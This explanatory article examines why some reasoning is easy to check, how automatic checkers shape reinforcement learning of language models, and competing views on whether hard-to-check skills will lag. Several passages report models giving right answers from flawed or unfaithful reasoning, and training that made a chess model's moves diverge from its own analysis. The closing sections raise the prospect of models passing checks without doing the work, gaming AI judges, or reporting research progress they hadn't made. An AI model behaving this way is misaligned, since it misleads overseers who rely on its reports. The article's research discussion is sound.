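# Verifiable and Unverifiable Reasoning: Why Some Reasoning Is Easy to Check and How That Shapes AI Training

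## What it means to check a piece of reasoning

Reasoning is *verifiable*, or checkable, when a reliable and practical procedure can show whether its result is right, as with a long multiplication or a finished sudoku. Other reasoning, such as a philosophical argument or a business plan, has no answer key or agreed test, so people judge it by weighing arguments or waiting to see what happens. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now learn much of their reasoning skill by attempting tasks that another program can score. Researchers disagree about how much this leaves the models weaker at tasks that no program can score.

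Whether a chess move is legal depends only on the rules and the position, so a short program can check it at once. Checking whether it is the *best* move is much harder. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a way to do this in principle, by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and then working backward from the wins, losses and draws. But Shannon estimated the number of continuations at roughly a 1 followed by 120 zeros, far more than any computer could go through. Programmers have done the whole calculation and stored the results for positions with seven pieces or fewer. For nearly every other position, the best available check is a chess engine, a program such as Stockfish that searches a limited number of moves ahead and estimates who stands better. Stockfish plays far better than any human, but it can't prove that a move is best in most of these positions.

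The third question is whether a formal proof is valid. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, where each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of its length or author. The program cannot check whether the formal statement being proved means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to read that statement and the definitions behind it.

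The fourth is whether utilitarianism is true. Utilitarianism is the doctrine that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A philosopher could write an argument against it in Lean, and the program would confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. That would settle very little, because people nearly always disagree about the premises. For example, utilitarians and their critics have long disagreed about whether it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy patient so that the organs save five others, and they don't agree on what would decide the matter. Reasoning like this, with no answer to look up and no agreed method, is called conceptual reasoning.

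### Checkers and their mistakes

An *automatic checker*, or verifier, is a program that scores an answer without human judgement. Examples include a proof checker, a set of software tests, and a simple comparison with a known answer. *Ground truth* is the correct answer itself, which is the standard for judging the checker. For legal moves in a game, the checker's result and the ground truth are the same, because the program applies the rules that define a legal move.

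A chess engine's verdict on the best move can be wrong, so researchers have to limit the error. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained language models to find the best move in positions with an average of 27 legal moves, and used Stockfish to judge what the models wrote about each position. They ran the engine to a search depth of 25 on the training positions and 30 on the test positions, because a deeper search gives a more precise verdict. Checking whether a move is legal requires no search, only the rules of chess.

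A checker can make two kinds of mistakes. A *false pass* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, such as a program that passes every test but crashes on an input the tests don't cover. A *false fail* is a right answer that the checker rejects. For example, a checker that compares answers character by character would reject 0.5 if the answer key has 1/2.

Chess again offers both a safe check and a risky one. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess test for language models, includes a training scheme that gives a model one score for playing a legal move and another for playing a move on a list of Stockfish's top choices. The legality score can hardly be wrong, but the top-choice score is 0 for any move off the list, even one that is just as good. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), another chess study, points out that chess has no one correct move to imitate.

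### Direct tests and answer keys

Anyone can check a sudoku solution against the puzzle without having solved it. Each row, column and box must hold the digits 1 to 9 once, and the starting digits must be unchanged. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a student answers 204, the number alone does not show whether it is right, so an examiner has to look at the answer key or solve the problem.

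The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the key *privileged information*, meaning something that helps the checker and that nobody knows how to produce from the problem and the proposed answer alone. Without the key, the essay argues, checking a competition answer becomes almost as hard as finding one, since a checker would mostly want to see the derivation. A programming task that comes with its own tests can be checked without privileged information, like the sudoku, but one that comes only with a description in plain English cannot be checked this way. A language model can write its own tests from the description and search for code that passes them, but this is a weaker check because the model may misread the description in the same way when writing both the tests and the code.

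An answer key exists only if someone has already solved the problem or built it backward from its answer, so tasks that need a key are useful for practice and exams but not for open questions. A direct test works on open questions too. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why checkable tasks suit AI, gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. One can check that a proposed arrangement fits, and measure the outer hexagon, without knowing the answer. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by generating many candidates and building on those that score well. As in chess, the test is limited because it can show that one arrangement is better than another, but not that it is the best possible.

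### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking the reasoning behind an answer is a separate job from checking the answer itself. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct. But the method is invalid, because the 6 in 16 is a digit, not a factor, and can't be cancelled. The same method turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is wrong.

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four fractions below 1 with a two-digit numerator and denominator for which this trick works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Excluding zeros, 360 such fractions have a numerator ending in the digit that begins the denominator, so the trick fails on 356 of them. People can still be slow to object. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who "cancelled" the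 sixes in 64/16 in front of a class and waited a whole minute before one student protested.

A checker that sees only the answer 1/4 gives the pupil full marks, but the method would almost certainly fail if the pupil had to do twenty fractions of the same pattern. Checking answers works as well as it does in large part because a long run of right answers on varied problems is strong evidence of a sound method, even though one right answer is weak evidence. The inference is weaker if the solver has memorised the answers or reached them by different reasoning from what is on the page.

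Language models sometimes reach a correct answer by guessing or recalling it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions in which a model jumps from disconnected reasoning to the correct answer. When the models had to answer those problems without showing any working, the correct answer was among their top candidates 83 percent of the time. Lucky guessing explains some of this where few answers are possible, but the paper attributes a significant part to memory of problems from training.

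*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 written solutions from three models and found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of the correct answers, depending on the model. These percentages would change with a different cut-off for "flawed", and they are a poor guide to the leading systems because the models were small. Still, they suggest that flawed reasoning behind correct answers is not rare.

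Training can also make the mismatch worse. Kim and colleagues first taught a Llama-based model to analyse several candidate moves in a fixed format, giving each an estimated chance of winning. They then trained it further, scoring its chosen move but not its analysis. The share of positions in which the model found the best move rose from 21.5 to 54.1 percent, but the share in which it chose the move its own analysis rated highest fell from 97.8 to 31.2 percent. For a Qwen model, this second share fell less, from 96.1 to 72.1 percent. A much smaller model showed the same pattern on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 44.6 to 76.0 percent, while the agreement between its working and its final answer fell from 82.1 to 62.1 percent.

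That study fixed the problem by also scoring the claims inside the analysis, which is possible in chess because a program can check each claim against the rules or the engine. With both scores, the Llama-based model found the best move in 54.5 percent of positions, and its choice matched its analysis in 98.5 percent. The choice of training examples also affects whether the reasoning fits the move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) first trained one chess model on single best moves and another on whole sequences of good play, then gave both the same kind of further training. The two ended up about equally strong, but only the model trained on sequences wrote reasoning that fit the move it chose.

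Even when a model's written reasoning fits its answer, it may not have produced that answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no drop in its performance on a formal reasoning task. A reader can still check and use a sound written argument, but it isn't good evidence of how the model reached its answer.

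### Why the cost of a score matters

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a person, a *reward model* (a model that has learned to predict how people or experts would rate an answer), an *AI judge* (a language model instructed to grade the answer) or an automatic checker. When it comes from an automatic checker, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLVR as replacing the reward model with a function that returns a positive number for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives a formal description, in which a model reads a prompt *x* and writes a response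 *y* piece by piece. If only the outcome counts, every piece but the last earns 0, and training aims to raise the average of *R(x, y)*, the score of the complete response. Scoring each step of the reasoning as well gives the model more information about where it went wrong, but requires a way to judge individual steps.

A score that takes little effort to compute is valuable because training uses so many attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. A person who spent one minute grading each attempt would have needed about 89,000 hours, or more than forty years of full-time work. In mathematics, the checker compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a marked place, with the known one. In programming,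 it ran the code against tests. Apart from a small requirement on format, the training did not restrict how the model reasoned. The model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the run.

Other projects are smaller but still require far too many checks to do by hand. One training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) called Dafny, a tool that checks whether software provably meets its specification, about 200,000 times. At these volumes, even a chess engine takes up significant processor time, so the ChessArena project ran Stockfish over its positions before training began to keep its processors free during the run.

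Models tend to improve at what the score measures exactly. In *The Weight of Silence*, reinforcement learning led a chess model to make fewer illegal moves and stop announcing false checkmates, but the quality of its moves levelled off. The paper points to the model's limited understanding of chess before this training, so the difficulty of checking good moves may not be the cause.

### A matter of degree

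Few tasks are wholly checkable or wholly uncheckable. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* breaks the idea into five properties, and a task can have more or less of each:

- people agree on what a good answer is
- checking one answer takes seconds
- many answers can go through the check at the same time
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the answer closely
- the check can rank answers, and not only pass or fail them

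Finding the best chess move does well on nearly all of these properties. Dionisopoulos and colleagues could grade every legal move from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) using an engine's ranking. Chess is weakest on the fourth property, because the engine is sometimes wrong. A new diet does worse. The essay's example, a diet of only bison and broccoli, takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. A business strategy is even harder to check, because the company gets only one try, the same market conditions will never recur, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. People do not agree on what a check of utilitarianism should look for, so it does poorly on the first property, and a faster check would not help.

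A task can also become easier to check if someone prepares in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. Sometimes this preparation helps only up to a point. For the essay's example request, "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players covers the easy answers, but someone still has to look up an obscure one, such as the reserve goalkeeper of a small-town club.

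## Three views of how far checkability limits AI

People in this debate mostly agree that language models learn fastest where a program can score their attempts. They disagree about how well models will do at other tasks, such as running an election campaign, writing a novel or choosing a research problem. Some expect AI to master whatever people can check and to stay patchy elsewhere. A second group thinks the gap will last until models can learn in a different way, and a third expects the harder skills to follow within a few years.

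### Checkability decides what AI masters

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei stated this view as "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei argues that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how checkable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. He measures checkability by the five properties already listed.

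These properties matter because a neural network improves through a very large number of small adjustments, each of which depends on a score. Quick checks that run in parallel allow more adjustments, and accurate checks that rank answers make each adjustment more useful. Wei thinks the speed of these cycles also explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Most tests only pass or fail an answer rather than ranking several, but averaging over many problems makes up for that. A model that solves 40 problems out of 100 is doing better than one that solves 35, even if no single problem allows partial credit.

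Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system. One problem it worked on, packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, has all five properties, since a program can measure many arrangements at once and a smaller outer hexagon is always better.

Machine learning researchers normally worry about overfitting, where a system does well on practice problems but badly on new ones. Wei points out that this worry disappears for an unsolved scientific problem, because solving it once is enough. A good check can therefore lead to a discovery even if the system learns nothing it can use elsewhere. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

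The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (November 2025), came to much the same conclusion by way of office work. In the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether someone could write the job down as a fixed procedure. Typing and bookkeeping qualified. Neural networks don't need a written procedure, because the programmer sets an objective and training searches for a network that meets it. For Karpathy the useful question is now whether an AI can practise the task, which depends on three conditions:

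- resettable: the AI can start a new attempt
- efficient: it can make a lot of attempts
- rewardable: an automated process can score each attempt

Karpathy's examples of tasks that meet these conditions include mathematics, programming and, less obviously, the amount of time people spend watching videos. Watching time isn't a right answer in the usual sense, but a computer can count it, so a network can learn to increase it. For tasks that don't meet the conditions, developers have to train the network to imitate human examples, or hope that skills learned elsewhere will carry over ("fingers crossed", as Karpathy puts it). Karpathy therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that draw on context and common sense.

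A task that is easy to check may still be hard for AI to learn. Alperen Keles first argued that verifiability is the limit on what AI can learn, then revised this to "verifiable progress", using the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but a wrong guess almost never shows whether the guesser is getting closer. In chess, a slightly better player wins slightly more often, so a learner can improve gradually. A model could learn the arithmetic and follow a known factoring procedure, but Keles doesn't count that as getting better at the task the way a model gets better at chess.

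As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most of the tests researchers have set for AI were easy to check and that AI has since solved most of them. Wei also says that hard-to-check tests are unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

Mathematics is better evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) traces how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar award.

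Wei's wording makes the law hard to refute, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If a checkable problem remains open, a defender of the law can always say that it is impossible or that AI will solve it later. A fairer test is to compare tasks that people find about equally hard and see whether AI masters the more checkable ones first.

### Checkable training leaves a lasting gap

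In June 2026, models were improving much more slowly at computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary programs and websites, than at programming. Yet ordering goods on a website is easier for most people than programming, and it is easy to check because the order either goes through or doesn't. The law implies that AI should have mastered it early. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel took the slow progress as a sign that something besides checkability matters.

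Patel mentions some plainer explanations. Models see far less good visual material than text in early training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes). But Patel thinks people underrate another reason, that a task must also be *replayable* (Patel's word is "grindable"). To train a model in programming, a company can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and have a thousand agents attempt the feature at once. It can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. It can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for practice, but in mid-2026 this still took a lot of human labour. Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could build these imitations itself.

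Replaying a task matters so much because models need far more examples than people do. A good score at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which steps worked. Comparing the successes with the failures across a thousand attempts from the same starting point gradually reveals which steps made a difference, which isn't possible with a single attempt.

Patel then turns to tasks for which nobody can build a copy, such as winning an election, winning a court case, trading at a profit, or building a company. The result of an election is easy to check because officials count the votes. But the count comes after months of work, and a losing candidate can't rerun the campaign with a different slogan on the same voters. An election would already score lower on Wei's list because its result is slow to arrive. Patel adds that the attempts themselves are scarce, so a faster or more accurate check would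 not help much.

AI companies are betting that the limits of checkability won't matter in the end. They expect that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings will teach a model general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague goal for weeks. The model could then learn an unfamiliar job while doing it. Patel asks whether such a model's advice could have been more useful to Lyndon Johnson in the 1948 Texas Senate race than his own instincts were, or whether the model could have built SpaceX starting with $100 million in 2002.

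Patel calls this an open question but offers a hint that the answer is no. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once told Patel that models trained on short passages of text may do worse on long ones. If skills don't carry over even from short passages to long ones, Patel reasons, they may not carry over from office tasks to founding a company. The evidence is thin, and Patel admits this may read too much into the remark.

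Six months earlier, Patel (2025) had been blunter in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel wrote that this whole approach was "doomed" if the companies were really close to building a human-like learner. A person who can learn on the job doesn't need to practice using every program beforehand.

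Patel's proposed remedy in June was to let models learn on the job too. A current model can learn a good deal during a session from its context (the text it can use while it works), but it loses all of that when the session ends. Keeping every session in context forever isn't practical. Patel calculates that one open model, Llama 3 70B, stores about 35 million times more information per token for text in its context than for text in its training data.

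So the lessons have to go into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *On-policy self-distillation* is one way to do this. A long session in effect produces two versions of the model, one with access to the whole session and one without. The version without access attempts a task, and at each token, training moves its predictions a little closer to those of the other version. This needs no automatic checker, and it gives feedback at every token instead of one score at the end.

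Patel also describes a more speculative idea called dreaming, in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. A game-playing system called EfficientZero did something similar, though a video game is much easier to simulate than a workplace. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it could probably beat a human who had played for the same time, partly because it imagined dozens of games for each step of the real one.

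Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and learn from the week's work if it got a thumbs up. That addresses the shortage of attempts better than the shortage of reliable verdicts. A manager can approve a week's work that turns out badly a year later, and the model would then learn the wrong lessons. Existing products don't show whether the plan would work. Patel's example, the code-completion tool in the editor Cursor, does learn from its users, but it learns only which suggestions they accept, and it draws on more than 400 million requests a day, far more data than one person's week contains.

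Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, also expects a gap, but his argument is about how much information a model can learn from its training. His paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025) measures this information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *pre-training*, the first stage of training, a model reads a vast amount of text and predicts each next token. GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens, and picking out one takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most 16 bits from each token it reads. Later in pre-training, it already predicts most of the text well, and the figure falls to about 3 bits.

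In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model writes a whole answer before it learns anything. If it passes a share *p* of the time, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 90 percent it is about 0.47 bits and at 99 percent about 0.08, because a verdict that everyone expected tells the model little. Dividing by the length of the answer gives the information per token. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, a reasonable guess for reasoning models in 2025, that is at most 0.0001 bits. For a task that takes a person an hour or two, Ord guesses a million tokens, which brings the maximum down to a millionth of a bit.

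According to the essay, these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A check that gives partial credit can convey more than one bit. The information also differs in value, since knowing whether you succeeded at a task is nearly always useful and knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment almost never is.

Reinforcement learning has clearly worked very well despite these figures. Ord suggests that this is because it teaches depth without breadth. Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at the game they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. The system that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pre-training, by contrast, taught models about subjects as varied as fashion, Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction, whether or not anyone had those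 subjects in mind. Ord hypothesises that as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, higher scores on the tasks they train for will be weaker evidence of improvement on other tasks.

The comparison with Atari is the weakest part of the argument. The Atari systems started from nothing, while a language model is trained on text about nearly everything before reinforcement learning begins, so it has much more to build on.

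Ord has also argued that the gains from this kind of training will shrink. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the claim that a company needs roughly 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning to match the improvement from giving the model 100 times more while it answers. A company that starts small can afford several tenfold increases, but each costs ten times as much as the last. In reply, Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast and that Ord's ratio is based on little data.

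Even in mathematics, AI has succeeded at only part of the work, according to Ord in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. Machines took over calculation long ago, and mathematicians moved on to higher-level work. Ord thinks choosing questions and inventing new fields are similarly higher-level than proof, and that human mathematicians will keep doing them until AI can learn to. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at everything, could easily be more than a decade away.

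### The gap is a delay of a few years

Benjamin Todd, who writes about how to prepare for advanced AI, thinks people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. A child who starts the piano two years after her sister plays worse at every age but may be learning just as fast. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), Todd says AI is "just a couple of years behind" on harder-to-check tasks and expects these gaps to close soon.

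Todd's first reason is that checkability is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but they take longer. For example, if a lawyer needs twenty minutes to grade a memo, grading as many attempts as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, about 5.3 million, would take nearly 1.8 million hours, or around 900 years of full-time work. That is expensive, but a large AI company could pay lawyers to grade some of the memos and train a reward model to imitate them for the rest. The argument works less well for elections, because the same race can't be rerun, however much money is available.

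Todd also expects skills to carry over from checkable tasks to others. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a similar impression from using the models. In a debate from August 2026 (Patel, *Ryan Greenblatt*), he describes them as extremely good at work with quick feedback and fairly good at the rest of research, and says they don't feel like narrow savants.

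Todd cites rapid gains in judging philosophical arguments, legal work, financial analysis and creative writing. He concedes that research taste (a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing), conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

*When AI builds itself*, from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, goes further. It reports that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve so far, including ones that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, so the figure depends on how accurately that model judged them.

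Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. An AI judge that knew how the session had ended then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 64 percent of the time for the best model in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Because the 129 moments were selected for the researcher's mistakes, the rise between models is better evidence than the 64 percent itself.

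Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that AI systems "fail at for a time, then get good at", as happened with explaining jokes. It also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose research problems.

Todd and Anthropic need measurements to show that AI is improving at a skill, and any skill that people can measure is already partly checkable. Their evidence hardly covers the tasks that Patel worries about most, such as building a company over ten years. Progress on the measured tasks makes progress on the others more likely, but nobody has shown that the two improve together.

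### Can AI research close the gap?

Todd also makes an argument that doesn't depend on those measurements. Even if today's training methods can't teach some skills, someone might discover methods that can. Finding better learning algorithms is probably a checkable task itself, because researchers can try a new algorithm and see whether it learns faster. On existing trends, Todd expects superhuman AI at many hard-to-check tasks in about four years. A new algorithm could make that happen much sooner, and Todd thinks one could be discovered in as little as a year.

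This argument also changed Patel's mind. In November 2026, five months after the essay on learning on the job, Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said it was most of a decade away. Patel still thinks that checkable training misses a great deal. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system that can solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit Patel's videos. But Patel now thinks narrow skills can achieve more than they seemed to before if AI research is one of them, because an AI that was superhuman only at AI research could design a successor that learns other things properly.

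In the August debate, Greenblatt had argued to Patel that AI research suits this kind of training. A company can have a model practise on small versions of the job, such as training a tiny language model on eight chips, and score the result automatically. AI researchers also get more feedback along the way than mathematicians do. Someone trying to train a model twice as fast can easily see when they are halfway there, while someone with an unfinished proof may not be able to tell how close they are. Improvements in AI can also usually be combined. Greenblatt expected skill on the small versions to carry over to real AI research, but described the likely result as "pretty good, but not amazing".

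Patel objected at the time that AI had produced specific mathematical results, such as counterexamples, but no new theory on the scale of group theory. Patel added that AI research also needs new ideas, such as the discovery of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more data and computing power. Greenblatt thought that machine learning is shallower than mathematics and that scaling laws are quick to explain once someone has found them. Greenblatt considered a feel for the details of experiments harder, and thought models were already improving at that.

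By November, Patel's answer was similar to Ord's. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions or invent new fields. That limitation matters a great deal to mathematicians, because they care about understanding. AI companies care whether a new method makes a model train faster or perform better, which they can find out without a theory of why it works.

An experiment at Anthropic shows both how well this can work and where it can fail. In April 2026, the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent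 over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But Anthropic reports that the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models it uses in its products, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring.

Cindy Wu, a critic who replied to Patel on the social network X, thinks that choosing the scoring is most of the work, because someone has to turn a vague aim like "general intelligence" into a number that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that advances in AI tend to spread beyond the task that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind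 today's language models, to improve machine translation, and later found that it was also good at generating images.

This answers part of Wu's objection, because the examples measure general ability and most would be hard to fake for long. But they don't measure whether a model can run a company or win over a jury, so Patel's argument still depends on the new learning algorithm being general enough to extend to those jobs by itself.

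A simple model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this disagreement affects timing. It separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is telling which small experiments will still work at full scale, which researchers can learn from feedback. The second is telling whether a measured gain has any real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts AI that outperforms top human experts in June 2027. If AI improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The factor of six is an assumption, but in the model even this much slower progress on an important skill delays the date by only twenty months, because progress on everything else keeps speeding up.

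### What each view predicts

A US Senate campaign involves all of these issues. Staff can check some of their work quickly and often, for example by sending two versions of a fundraising email and comparing the donations. They can't check their choice of campaign theme or a decision to attack a rival in September as quickly or as often.

If Wei and Karpathy are right, AI will become very good at the emails but stay unreliable on strategy until someone finds a way to score it. Patel's June argument implies that more practice on emails won't fix this, and that strategy will improve noticeably only after models start learning from real campaigns. Ord would expect each new model to beat the last by a wide margin on the tasks its makers trained it for, and by much less on a campaign. Todd would expect AI to be a couple of years behind on strategy and to catch up by around 2030, perhaps sooner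 if AI research produces a better way to learn.

All three views imply that AI should currently be better at programming and mathematics than at other subjects, so that lead doesn't show which view is right. Four other things would help distinguish between them.

One question is whether people can trust the checks. According to verifier's law, AI will master whatever a check rewards, but if a model can pass the check without doing the work, it may not master the task people wanted done. The same problem would undermine the hope that AI research can close the gap, since an AI that games its research scores would report progress it hadn't made.

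The views also depend on whether an AI judge with a good rubric can grade work such as a legal memo or a campaign plan nearly as well as an expert. If it can, models could be trained on many tasks that now look uncheckable, as Todd expects. If models instead learn to get high grades from the judge without doing better work, the range of tasks they can practise on stays close to the one Karpathy described.

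Ord and Todd disagree most directly about transfer. They could both accept every result on the trained tasks and still make opposite predictions about the untrained ones. Researchers can test this by training a model on mathematics alone, for example, and then measuring how well it writes or reasons about law.

The last is the pace at which hard-to-check skills improve. They may follow the same curve as checkable skills with a constant delay of, say, two years, or they may follow a flatter curve and fall further behind over time. With only a year or two of data, the two patterns can look much alike, particularly when different tests measure the two kinds of skill on different scales.

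## Why some answers are easier to check than to find

One way to find the prime factors of 8051 is to divide it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, but the next one, 83, divides it exactly and gives 97. Checking this result takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The numbers 83 and 97 are also a *certificate* for the answer "8051 is not prime". A certificate is extra information supplied with an answer to make it quick to check.

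The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as numbers grow. Two extra digits make the search by division about ten times as long but hardly lengthen the multiplication needed to check the answer. For a 100-digit number with two 50-digit factors, the search could require dividing by nearly 10⁴⁸ primes, while the check takes about 2,500 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could do on paper.

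One slow method doesn't prove that finding is hard, though. A person might notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². This difference of two squares factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which gives 83 × 97 without any searching. Mathematicians know faster methods for large numbers too, but no published method lets ordinary computers factor the 600-digit numbers used in encryption. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. When people call a problem hard, they often mean only that nobody has published an easy way to solve it.

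### The class NP

Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in *polynomial time*: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. More exactly, a type of question is in NP if there is a fast checking program V such that, for every question x of that type,

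the answer to x is yes ⇔ there is a short certificate w for which V(x, w) = 1.

If x is "does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", then w can be 83, and V does the division.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose the head of Meta asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names is a certificate, because a computer can look up all 44,850 pairs in moments. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. Nobody knows a short certificate for showing that no such group exists either, and the definition of NP doesn't require one, since it requires a quick check only when the answer is yes.

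P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly from scratch. All of P lies inside NP, because a checker that can work out the answer quickly doesn't need the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that every question whose answer can be checked quickly can also be answered quickly. Fortnow's friendship problem belongs to a group of tens of thousands of problems, including colouring a map in three colours and planning the shortest tour of a list of cities. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

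Nearly all experts expect that P and NP are different, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it, and Fortnow did not expect AI to do so soon. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the chance that they are different at 96 percent and was less sure that a proof was far off. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 percent in the autumn and then raised it by one point, in response to two discoveries by AI.

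The estimate fell because of a discovery about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver must find values for *n* true-or-false variables that meet a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Many computer scientists believed that any method must take time that grows exponentially with *n*, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

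This has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and conditions. The observable universe has about 2 to the power 266 atoms.

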